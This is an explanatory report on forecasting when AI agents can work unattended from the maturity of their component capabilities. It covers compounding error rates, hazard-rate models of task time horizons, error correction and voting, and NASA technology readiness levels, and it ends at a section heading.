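# Forecasting when AI systems will work on their own from how well their parts work

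## What it means to forecast a system from its parts

People often forecast automation by breaking a job into parts, finding that machines can already do each part, and concluding that a machine will soon do the whole job unattended. They have reasoned this way about translation, speech, driverless cars and household robots. Many now do so about *AI agents*, which are language models that take many actions in a row through software tools to finish a task.

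An office agent that pays a company's bills has to read each invoice that arrives by email, match it to the purchase order the company issued earlier, write to the supplier if the two disagree, and send the money. In 2026, each of these steps works in some existing system. Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, a market-research note on accounts payable (the department that pays suppliers), describes software that extracts data from invoices in varied layouts, matches invoices to orders that have only partly arrived, and answers suppliers' routine questions. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) catalogues more than 140 specialised agents, with separate entries for capturing invoices, matching them, settling disputes with suppliers and detecting fraud. Software that sends bank transfers is older than these systems.

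Each of these abilities is a *component capability*, something the task requires that people can test separately, such as reading the total off an invoice. Its *maturity* is how well and how widely people have shown it to work, from a single laboratory demonstration to routine daily use. The office agent's components differ in maturity. According to Forrester, many organisations already run invoice capture without supervision, while fraud detection is at an earlier stage.

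### The argument and its missing premises

People usually reason that machines have every ability the task needs, so only assembly remains. They consider assembly ordinary engineering, so they expect a system that does the task unattended to follow soon.

The inventory is worth taking. If no machine could read an invoice, nobody would be about to sell one that pays them. But to get from working parts to an unattended whole, the argument needs five more premises, and forecasters seldom state them:

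- The list of abilities is complete.
- Each ability works on the inputs that the others give it.
- The conditions of the tests match the conditions of use.
- Failures are rare enough for what is at stake.
- Someone can show that they are that rare.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how agents fail, concludes that agents competent at sub-skills do not reliably succeed at whole tasks. The reasons may lie in the premises behind forecasting a system from its parts.

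### Abilities nobody listed

A worked example in *TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' mistakes to their causes, describes an agent handling a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. The agent looked up the purchase order, found that the amounts agreed, and correctly recorded a match. But it was following an outdated written procedure that treated invoices under $50,000 as standard, although company policy now required the procurement department to review anything over $25,000. The vendor's record carried a flag calling for that review, but the agent passed over the flag because the procedure did not mention it.

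The agent's reading, querying and matching all worked, but it lacked the habit of checking whether a rulebook was out of date. Few people would list that habit among the things an accounts clerk does.

People who build the most capable models have disagreed, on a much larger scale, about whether all the necessary parts exist. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. If Hassabis was right, some of the remaining work was research, which is much harder to schedule than assembling existing parts.

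### Clean inputs and real ones

The office agent is a *pipeline*, in which each component takes the previous component's output as its input. The matching step receives only the reading step's transcription of the invoice. Testing the matching step on correctly transcribed invoices therefore doesn't show how it performs when the transcription has small errors.

Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge or Calculator?*, ran this comparison on a chain of nine investment tasks. The first task turns a client's mandate (the limits the client sets on a portfolio) into structured data, and the last produces a rebalanced portfolio. The portfolio stayed within the mandate in all 33 runs when the researchers gave every task correct inputs, but in none of 33 when each task used the agent's own earlier outputs. The portfolios that broke the mandate were otherwise close to the theoretical best.

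The failure began at one handoff, where the first stage wrote the mandate in a plausible but non-standard form. The component that builds the constraints could not find several limits in that form and silently dropped them. The monitoring stage then compared the portfolio with the same defective mandate and reported no problems. Bek and colleagues tested only one older model, GPT-4.1, on one mandate, and some of the trouble came from the tools they supplied. They therefore present the result as proof that this failure exists and do not estimate how common it is. The result does show that passing checks can provide very little assurance if they all rely on the same mistaken input.

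An agent can also do worse on some parts of a task when it has to do all of them. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write software for the seven stages of an analysis of fruit-fly behaviour, first one stage at a time and then all together. Agents that usually passed certain stages in isolation passed them less often when they had to build the whole pipeline. The researchers graded those stages independently of anything upstream, so inherited errors cannot explain the drop. They suspect that the agents struggled with the long instructions and with keeping track of an extended job.

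Engineers sometimes remove the handoffs between components by building an *end-to-end system*, a single trained model that replaces the whole chain. For example, one network can turn spoken English directly into spoken French, without a separate speech recogniser, translator and voice synthesiser. A list of components is a poor basis for forecasting such a system, and can make the forecast too early or too late, because the finished model may not contain anything that corresponds to them.

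### Tests and use

Every system has an *operating domain*, which is the set of places, conditions and requests its makers built it for. The idea comes from driving, where Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives as examples freeway traffic jams and one neighbourhood in good weather. The office agent's domain might be invoices in English, from approved suppliers, with a purchase order on file. A test also has a domain, usually with fewer messy cases than the one a customer has in mind.

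For *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) built imitation hospital and insurance websites and gave agents 135 administrative tasks to do on them. To isolate the paperwork, they left out CAPTCHAs, multi-factor logins and sessions that time out. This is a sensible experimental design, but even a perfect score would not show whether an agent could log in to the real websites.

Researchers and practitioners also seem to look for failures in different places. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares failures described in research papers with failures recorded on GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report faults. Failures in carrying out actions, including tool calls, commands and connections to other software, make up 65.5% of the GitHub records and 17.4% of those from research papers.

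In one nasty case of this sort, an agent sends an instruction to pay and gets a reply that leaves it unclear whether the payment went through. If the agent guesses wrong, it may pay the supplier twice or not at all. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) with such replies on twelve kinds of task that change records, bookings or code. With ordinary replies, the agents completed 70 of 180 attempts. With ambiguous replies, they completed 67 of 180 when the operation had succeeded, but only 14 when it had not taken effect. In 235 of the 310 attempts where the ambiguous reply appeared, the agent neither successfully checked whether the operation had taken effect nor successfully retried it. A demonstration in which every payment went through would not have exposed this weakness. The test did not include the leading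 proprietary models, which may well do better.

### How rare is rare enough

*Reliability* is the probability that a system completes a task correctly under stated conditions. If an agent handles 99 of every 100 routine invoices correctly, its reliability on that task is 99%. Engineers count reliability in *nines*. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three.

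Some researchers define reliability more broadly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to include how consistently an agent behaves from run to run, how it copes with disturbances, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. These properties matter a lot to anyone buying an office agent. But a forecast of unattended work needs the success rate first, so this report uses "reliability" to mean the success rate.

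The number of nines a task requires depends on how bad a failure would be and on whether anyone will catch it. In *New Paper*, a post about the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that high-stakes autonomous work requires three to five nines. They expect each additional nine to be about as hard to achieve as the last, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level. They concede that a straight-line projection of their data would bring agents to full reliability in about three years, but they don't believe that projection.

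Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees with part of this picture. In *Self-driving car bets*, Christiano (2023) accepts that there is a "big gap" between pretty good and good enough, and thinks it applies throughout machine learning. But he considers driving unusual because it demands a long run of snap judgements with no chance to check them, whereas software engineers can test their work before anyone relies on it. Whether he is right depends largely on how many jobs come with a *checker*, an easy and trustworthy test of whether a step or result is correct. A test suite does this for code. A rule that line items must sum to the total checks only a small part of an invoice. The test has to be trustworthy, as the investment chain's monitoring stage showed.

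Published scores can mislead a forecaster about how close AI systems are to working on their own. On the hospital tasks, Bedi and colleagues found that the best agent at individual subtasks passed 82.8% of them, while the best agent at whole tasks finished only 36.3%. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work that runs across several business applications. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the available credit for partial progress but finished 3.8% of the tasks. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a long task offers many chances to fail.

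Low scores on whole tasks can also rise fast. Newer models have overtaken the ones in both tests. Bedi and colleagues also trained an open model on just 100 examples, which raised its success rate on unseen tasks by 23 percentage points and put it ahead of the best commercial agent they had tested.

The *time horizon*, a popular measure that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks, is easy to misread in a similar way. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the agent has about even odds of completing a two-hour task, not that it can work unsupervised for two hours.

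Even a system that is reliable enough may be hard to certify. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, estimated that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. They estimated that this would take the fleets of the time tens and sometimes hundreds of years, so test drives alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

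The office agent is easier to forecast, because a company can test it on thousands of old invoices whose correct handling it already knows. Those tests help much less in predicting how the agent will handle a new kind of fraud. The company can't simply rely on the agent's stated confidence either. On one of the two benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used, most models' confidence estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

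### What counts as arrival

Two forecasters can agree on all of this and still give dates years apart because they are forecasting different events. Much of the confusion is about what role people still play. *Autonomy* means doing a whole task without a person watching or standing ready to take over. An agent that prepares payments for a clerk to approve is not autonomous, however well it prepares them. The clerk is a *human fallback*, a person who monitors, corrects or takes over when the system cannot continue.

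The car industry built its definitions around this point. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines Levels 0 to 5, sorts driving systems by the roles of the user and the machine. At Level 3 the car drives itself but relies on a person to respond when it asks for help. At Levels 4 and 5 it doesn't rely on such a person, as the European glossary entry *DDT fallback-ready user* (FAME, 2025) explains. An earlier edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016) points out that driving and dealing with a failure are separate functions, and that a system may be capable of one but not the other. A list of driving skills could easily omit the ability to deal with a failure. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) applies the same approach to software. At one level the user works alongside the agent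 and can take over at any time, while at a higher level the user mostly approves consequential actions.

Forecasts run together four events that can be decades apart:

| Event | What happens | The office agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | The system does the task under conditions its makers chose | It pays a sample invoice on stage |
| Supervised product | Customers use it, with a human fallback | A clerk approves each payment |
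| Unattended service in a limited domain | It works without a human fallback inside a stated operating domain | It pays small invoices from known suppliers, and staff handle the rest |
| General replacement of people | It does the task nearly everywhere that people used to do it | Companies stop employing people to pay bills |

The dates in every case that follows, from machine translation to AI agents, refer to these four events. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has stressed the step from demonstration to product, which is only one of the three gaps between the events.

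Accounts payable in 2026 fits several rows of the table at once, so someone could cite evidence that AI already pays the bills or that it doesn't. Invoice capture is an unattended service at many organisations. For the department as a whole, Forrester speaks of "supervised autonomy" and warns that vendors advertise real autonomy far more often than they deliver it. *The State of Accounts Payable Market Report 2026*, from SSON, a network for business-services managers, finds that most organisations still estimate they have automated less than 20% of their accounts payable work.

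Even a carefully worded forecast can have this problem. In 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023, and he conceded that month. A reader pointed to eight cities where one company, Cruise, was operating or preparing to. Others replied that the San Francisco service had a waiting list and that many users could ride only in half the city, between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. Nearly three years later the rival service Waymo listed eleven cities, and Christiano judged that deployment overall had gone faster than most technical people expected in 2016.

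## How reliability falls as steps are added

Suppose the office agent takes 20 steps to pay an invoice and gets each step right 95% of the time. If any mistake spoils the payment, and mistakes at different steps are independent, the agent will pay only about 36% of invoices correctly. Of every 100 invoices, 95 will be free of mistakes after the first step, about 90 after the second and about 86 after the third.

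The general rule for a chain in which every step must succeed is that the reliability of the whole equals the product of the reliabilities of the steps:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Engineers call this Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on Germany's V-1 flying bomb in the Second World War. According to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), the first ten V-1s all exploded on the launching pad or came down early in the English Channel, even though their builders had taken great care over the parts. Lusser traced the failures to the number of parts that all had to work. He probably drew on earlier work by a colleague, Erich Pieruschka, according to *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* (Jones, 2015). After the war, Lusser joined Wernher von Braun's rocket programme in Alabama and pointed out that an unmanned missile's parts need to be orders of magnitude more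 reliable than a piloted aircraft's, because the missile has many more parts working in series.

When every step has the same reliability p, the product is p^n. A hundred steps at 99% give 37%, and a hundred steps at 99.9% give 90%. Steps with different reliabilities are multiplied in the same way. *Reliability of the Saturn Class Vehicles* (Rees, 1965) lists NASA's preliminary goals for the Saturn V Moon rocket as 95% for each of the three stages, 99.2% for the guidance unit and 95% for the ground equipment. Their product is 81%, well below the reliability of the weakest part.

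Lusser's law takes each part's reliability from a separate test and assumes that failures are independent. An exact version of the rule avoids this assumption by multiplying each step's success rate *given that all the earlier steps succeeded*. If all the failures in the 20-step example come from the same badly scanned 5% of invoices, the agent pays the other 95% correctly. If each step fails on a different 5% of invoices, it pays none correctly. So 20 parts that each work 95% of the time can make a system that works anywhere from 0% to 95% of the time, with independent failures giving 36%.

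### Small gains per step

The rule also gives the number of steps an agent has even odds of finishing. Setting p^n equal to 0.5 and solving for n gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks make progress look slower than it is. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has even odds of finishing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has even odds of finishing 693. On a test of single steps, that improvement is less than one percentage point, so someone reading the scores could easily conclude that progress had stalled. A much bigger improvement matters far less at lower accuracy, where going from 50% to 60% per step only increases the length from 1 step to 1.4.

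When errors are rare, the number of steps a system can complete with a 50% chance of success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the number of steps, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number by ten. METR has measured steady exponential growth in the length of tasks that agents can finish, which requires only that the error rate keep halving at a steady pace. A forecaster who expects the whole system to improve as slowly as its components' success rates rise from 99% towards 100% will predict that it will work on its own later than it does.

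By the same formula, an agent can complete far fewer steps if it must succeed more than half the time. At 99.9% reliability per step, it has a 50% chance of finishing 693 steps, but for a 90% chance the limit is 105 steps, and for a 99% chance it is 10. To pay 99% of invoices correctly at 40 steps each, the office agent can fail only about one step in 4,000.

### A constant chance of failure

Most real tasks don't have countable steps. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines last, avoids this problem by using a *hazard rate*, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied hazard rates to METR's time horizons, again measuring a task's length by how long it takes a human.

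Ord's model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and the agent's half-life is its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

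In this model, the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 99% horizon is ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 of the 50% horizon, or about 1/69. An agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes. The predicted 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's data at the time, the measured fraction was a quarter (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

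Ord converted these fractions into delays. METR's horizons had been doubling every seven months, so a tenfold increase (3.3 doublings) takes 23 months. Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, therefore takes about two years. By Ord's rounded figures, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about one year after the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about two years after, the 99% horizon about four and the 99.9% horizon about six. These delays are proportional to the doubling time, so if horizons doubled every four months, an extra nine would take 13 months.

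This result is very useful to forecasters because it lets them use a 50% success rate to estimate roughly when AI systems will work reliably. But the result depends on the shape of the curve at high reliability, where there is the least evidence.

Ord also noticed that METR's human testers did not fit the model. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would mean a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but theirs was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from mistakes, or that the figure might come from combining people of different ability.

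### A chance of failure that falls

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that lets the hazard rate change as a task goes on. Under this curve the chance of finishing a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The number λ sets the time scale, and k sets how the hazard rate changes over time. When k = 1, the rate is constant and the curve matches Ord's. When k is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a part that wears out. When k is below 1, the rate falls, so an agent that has survived the first stretch is less likely to fail in the next one of the same length. At k = 0.6, the rate drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

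Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most advanced ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Better models had a lower hazard rate throughout a task, but k showed no relation to model size. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and taking about 0.6 as the typical value of k.

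A falling hazard rate sounds like good news, and for long tasks it is. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds 6% of the time if k = 1 and 20% of the time if k = 0.6. On short tasks the agent does worse than the constant-hazard model suggests, because more of its failures come early. The horizon at success rate p, as a share of the 50% horizon, is

(ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

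For p = 0.99, the expression in brackets is about 1/69, and raising it to the power 1/0.6 gives about 1/1,160. The agent with even odds of completing an eight-hour task would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 25 seconds, instead of seven minutes. At k = 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, the fraction is about 1/110 and the tasks last a little over four minutes. If k stays at 0.6 while horizons double every seven months, each extra nine of reliability takes 39 months instead of 23.

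### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

METR fits a different curve, the log-logistic:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives the horizon at each success rate as a share of the 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 1 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
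| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/7 |
| 90% | 1/7 | 1/9 | 1/23 |
| 99% | 1/69 | 1/99 | 1/1,160 |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 1/999 | 1/54,000 |

The curves behind the log-logistic and Weibull columns nearly coincide where most of the data lie, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twelve. Both give a success rate of 20% on tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon. On tasks a quarter as long as that horizon, they give 80% and 74% respectively. Detecting this gap of six percentage points takes several hundred independent tasks of roughly that length, and METR's whole suite has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours.

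Fitting the curves to real results hasn't settled which is better. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested the curves on families of related tasks left out of the fitting, and found that the Weibull and most versions of the logistic predicted the results about equally well. In the fits that Ord discusses, though, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one. Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

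The choice of curve can matter a lot even at 50%. In one experiment, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. This hypothetical agent is strictly better than the real one, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The log-logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failures on very short tasks. When a few occur, the whole curve flattens to fit them, which raises the estimate for long tasks.

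The Weibull curve also gives absurd results at the extremes. With k = 0.37 and a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, it implies that people are 99% reliable only on tasks lasting about a twentieth of a second. Ord slightly favors the Weibull curve as more plausible a priori but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, which seems right. Someone who needs to know whether an agent is 99% reliable on a particular job will have to measure it on that job.

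### Whether agents get steadier as they go

A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce a k below 1 even if agents don't make fewer mistakes as they settle into a task, as Ord warned in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves the extent of this problem in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*.

Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% chance of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10% chance. On average, an agent has a 37% chance of failing in the first ten minutes. After an hour, nearly all the tasks still running are easy ones, so the chance of failing in the next ten minutes is only 10%. The average hazard rate has fallen, although the agent hasn't become more reliable at either kind of task. Zhao shows that a mixture of constant hazards can produce any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less, or any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less. Under Zhao's model, even tasks whose hazard rises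 as they go on could have produced METR's curves.

Running the same agent on the same task several times helps to separate these explanations. If failures were random, an agent would often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if failures were independent. Much of the unreliability therefore seems to come from particular tasks that a given agent nearly always fails.

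At the same average success rate, the office agent could be quite usable or hopeless, depending on whether it fails at random or on certain kinds of invoice. If it fails at random, a second attempt will often work, but sorting invoices beforehand won't help. If it reliably fails on certain kinds, retrying is mostly wasted effort, but the company can send those invoices to a clerk and let the agent handle the rest unattended.

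Reading a survival curve as the course of a single task assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao also tested this assumption, in four experiments with two open models. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. So a component's score on a short test may be higher than its accuracy in a longer task, even before any errors have built up.

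Ord (2025) offered the constant hazard rate as a baseline for measuring departures, and it remains useful for that. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, still lists as an open problem whether reliability on long tasks "admits any general predictive theory at all". It also notes that the same model completes measurably longer tasks when engineers put better software around it to manage its memory, run its tools and retry what fails. A hazard rate therefore describes a whole system on a particular set of tasks, and engineers can lower it without changing the model.

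### Catching mistakes

One way for engineers to make agents more reliable on long tasks is to let them correct their errors. The product rule assumes that any error ruins the task, but a clerk who notices a mistyped total loses only a few seconds. An agent with a 2% error rate per step finishes a 100-step task 13% of the time if it can't fix any errors. If it catches and fixes nine in ten before they do any harm, its effective error rate falls to 0.2% and it finishes 82% of the time. If it fixes only half, it finishes 37% of the time.

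In this calculation, catching nine in ten errors improves overall reliability exactly as much as cutting every step's error rate to a tenth, and it may be far easier. This is the strongest reason to expect AI systems to do long unattended work in software, where a test suite can catch errors, sooner than per-step error rates alone would suggest.

An agent can repair a mistake only if it notices the mistake and can undo it. A transfer to a fraudster's account usually can't be undone. In Bek and colleagues' investment chain, the monitoring stage didn't notice the mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to check their own answers only partly helped. A forecaster who puts a 90% repair rate into the formula is assuming a good checker, and should be able to say what that checker is.

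### Spares and votes

Building in spares also avoids the product rule, because the system no longer needs every part to work. Lusser seems to have underestimated this. According to The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*, he told a reporter in the mid-1950s that "man can never go to the moon" because too much could go wrong. Apollo 11 landed there a few months after he died in January 1969.

Pessimists about the Saturn I, an earlier rocket in the same programme, overlooked its ability to survive the failure of a part. Before its first flight, a contractor put its reliability at about 77%, and some reliability theorists expected worse. By July 1965, all nine of its flights had succeeded. If its true reliability had been 77%, the chance of this would have been about 9%, so the estimate was probably too low. The rocket's first stage had eight engines but could do its job with seven. On the sixth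 flight, an engine failed about 90 seconds after launch, and the rocket still reached the proper orbit. Rees, then a deputy director of the NASA centre that built it, wrote that the mission would have been lost without this spare capacity. For the electronics of the later Saturns, his engineers made extensive use of triplicate circuits with majority voting.

The contractor had also started from failure rates typical of electronic components at the time, but NASA's engineers showed that the ones they had chosen failed less often. According to Jones, overly cautious component failure rates led to a very low calculated chance of success for Apollo, and NASA responded by playing down numerical reliability analysis altogether.

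The arithmetic of voting is very favourable if errors are independent. Suppose three copies of a component each have a 1% error rate and the system goes with the majority. It goes wrong only if at least two copies do, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%. On a 100-step task, that raises the success rate from 37% to 97%.

Voting helps much less when the copies make the same errors. If a tenth of each copy's errors are shared by all three, the voted error rate is about 0.12%, four times the rate for independent errors, and the 100-step task succeeds 88% of the time. If all their errors are shared, voting doesn't help at all. Three runs of one language model share the same training and prompt, so a misleading invoice may well mislead all three. The unanimous failures in METR's data are also evidence that runs share errors. Sinha and colleagues found that majority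 voting only slightly lengthened the tasks their models could execute.

### Mistakes that breed mistakes

Repair and voting make a system more reliable than you would expect from multiplying the success rates of its steps. But Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate a tendency in language models that makes them less reliable.

One study tested whether models fail at long tasks because they cannot work out what to do or because they make mistakes while doing it. To remove the need to plan, the researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model that got a constant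 95% or so of turns right would reach 50% at about turn 15. Qwen3-32B started out nearly perfect, so its accuracy per turn must have fallen along the way.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer, which is known to hurt language models' performance, or because the models' earlier errors led to more errors. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the history a model saw to vary the share of its past answers that were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect, so length alone did not explain their decline. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Making the models bigger did not eliminate the effect. The researchers suspect it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way,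 since a text full of errors is likely to continue with more.

Under self-conditioning, the chance of an error at each step rises after the first mistake, so a forecast that multiplies first-step accuracies will be too optimistic. Qwen3 models that reason at length before each answer avoided this effect, and their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. For models that answer immediately, removing the history reduced the effect.

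The researchers then measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering without any reasoning, managed no more than six. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the product rule, those three scores correspond to about one error in 540 steps, one in 1,900 and one in 10,000. All three models would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps, so such a test would hardly distinguish them. The models date from 2025, so their ranking matters less than how large a difference a short test can miss.

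Adding numbers is very different from office work, and Sinha and colleagues describe success at their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Their scoring also gave no credit to a model that made a mistake and later corrected it, so the test is stricter than many jobs. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including one that involves shopping on a website.

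### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined fresh contexts with voting and tested the combination on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, the leading models of the time succeeded with five or six disks, but their success rates collapsed with more.

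The researchers used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, for each move. Each call included the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, which went into the next call. No call included the rest of the history, so old errors could not build up in the context. *LEAD*, a 2026 paper on long puzzles, calls this approach atomic decomposition.

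For each move the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a model answers correctly with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same, the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly what the researchers saw on short answers, the chance of a million correct moves without voting is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Even a model that was wrong one time in ten would need a lead of just eight votes for a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle.

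The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using agreement between answers instead of an outside checker to choose each move. Shared errors were again the weak point. The first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independent errors would produce, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding answers that were very long or wrongly formatted, on the theory that a long answer to a simple move is a sign of faulty reasoning. This barely lowered the average error rate but removed many of the shared errors.

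This result proves that a mediocre component can support an extremely long task, but only if the task has certain features. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. A short description of the disks holds everything the next call needs, so the system could discard the history. Each step is so small that a model usually gets it right, and correct answers are identical, so a program can check answers by comparing them.

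The method would quickly fail with larger steps. If each call had to make many moves, complete answers from different calls would rarely match, and the researchers calculate that the cost of reaching agreement grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. They also acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. Programmers have often already automated tasks that split up this neatly.

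Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems can be divided in this way. Two good replies to an angry supplier will almost never match word for word, so counting identical replies cannot be used to choose one. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but this adds another step that can fail.

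## Spacecraft and weapons programmes: rating the maturity of parts

NASA and the US Department of Defense formally rate the maturity of a new technology before they build a spacecraft or weapon around it. Records from dozens of their programmes show how well the maturity of the parts predicts when the whole system will be ready. "Ready" means delivered and usable, usually with people operating it, so these records measure delay and provide little evidence about autonomy.

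### Nine levels of readiness

NASA introduced *technology readiness levels* in the 1980s, according to Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*. The scale has nine levels:

| Level | What engineers have done |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or an application |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function works |
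| 4 | Tested a component or a rough bench version in the laboratory |
| 5 | Tested it in a relevant environment, which imitates the conditions of use |
| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype of the system or subsystem in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype of the system in space |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it for flight |
| 9 | Flown the actual system on successful missions |

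Each level requires a particular kind of evidence. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* specifies a peer-reviewed publication for completing level 1. For level 5, engineers combine the basic components with reasonably realistic supporting equipment and test them in simulated conditions. Level 6 requires a representative prototype well beyond the bench version, which the National Academies' *Criteria for Technology Readiness Levels* calls "a major step up". At level 7, the technology has its final form, fit and function and works in real operating conditions. A new satellite radio might reach level 5 as a bench assembly in a vacuum chamber, level 6 as a nearly final unit in the same chamber, and level 7 when a prototype works in orbit.

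People disagree about how much of this evidence a programme needs before it starts developing a product. Defense Department policy allows a start at level 6. In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, considers level 7 the low-risk choice. But it counts satellites as mature at level 6 because testing in space is so difficult.

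People also disagree about the ratings. In 2026 the office running an Army programme to replace the Stinger anti-aircraft missile rated some technologies as less mature than its contractors, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, had reported. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026), officials couldn't say definitively why, but suggested the contractors may have read the definitions more loosely. Chuniversiteit, a software-engineering blog, warns that when colleagues can't agree on a rating, those with more power and influence decide it.

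### Rating the connections

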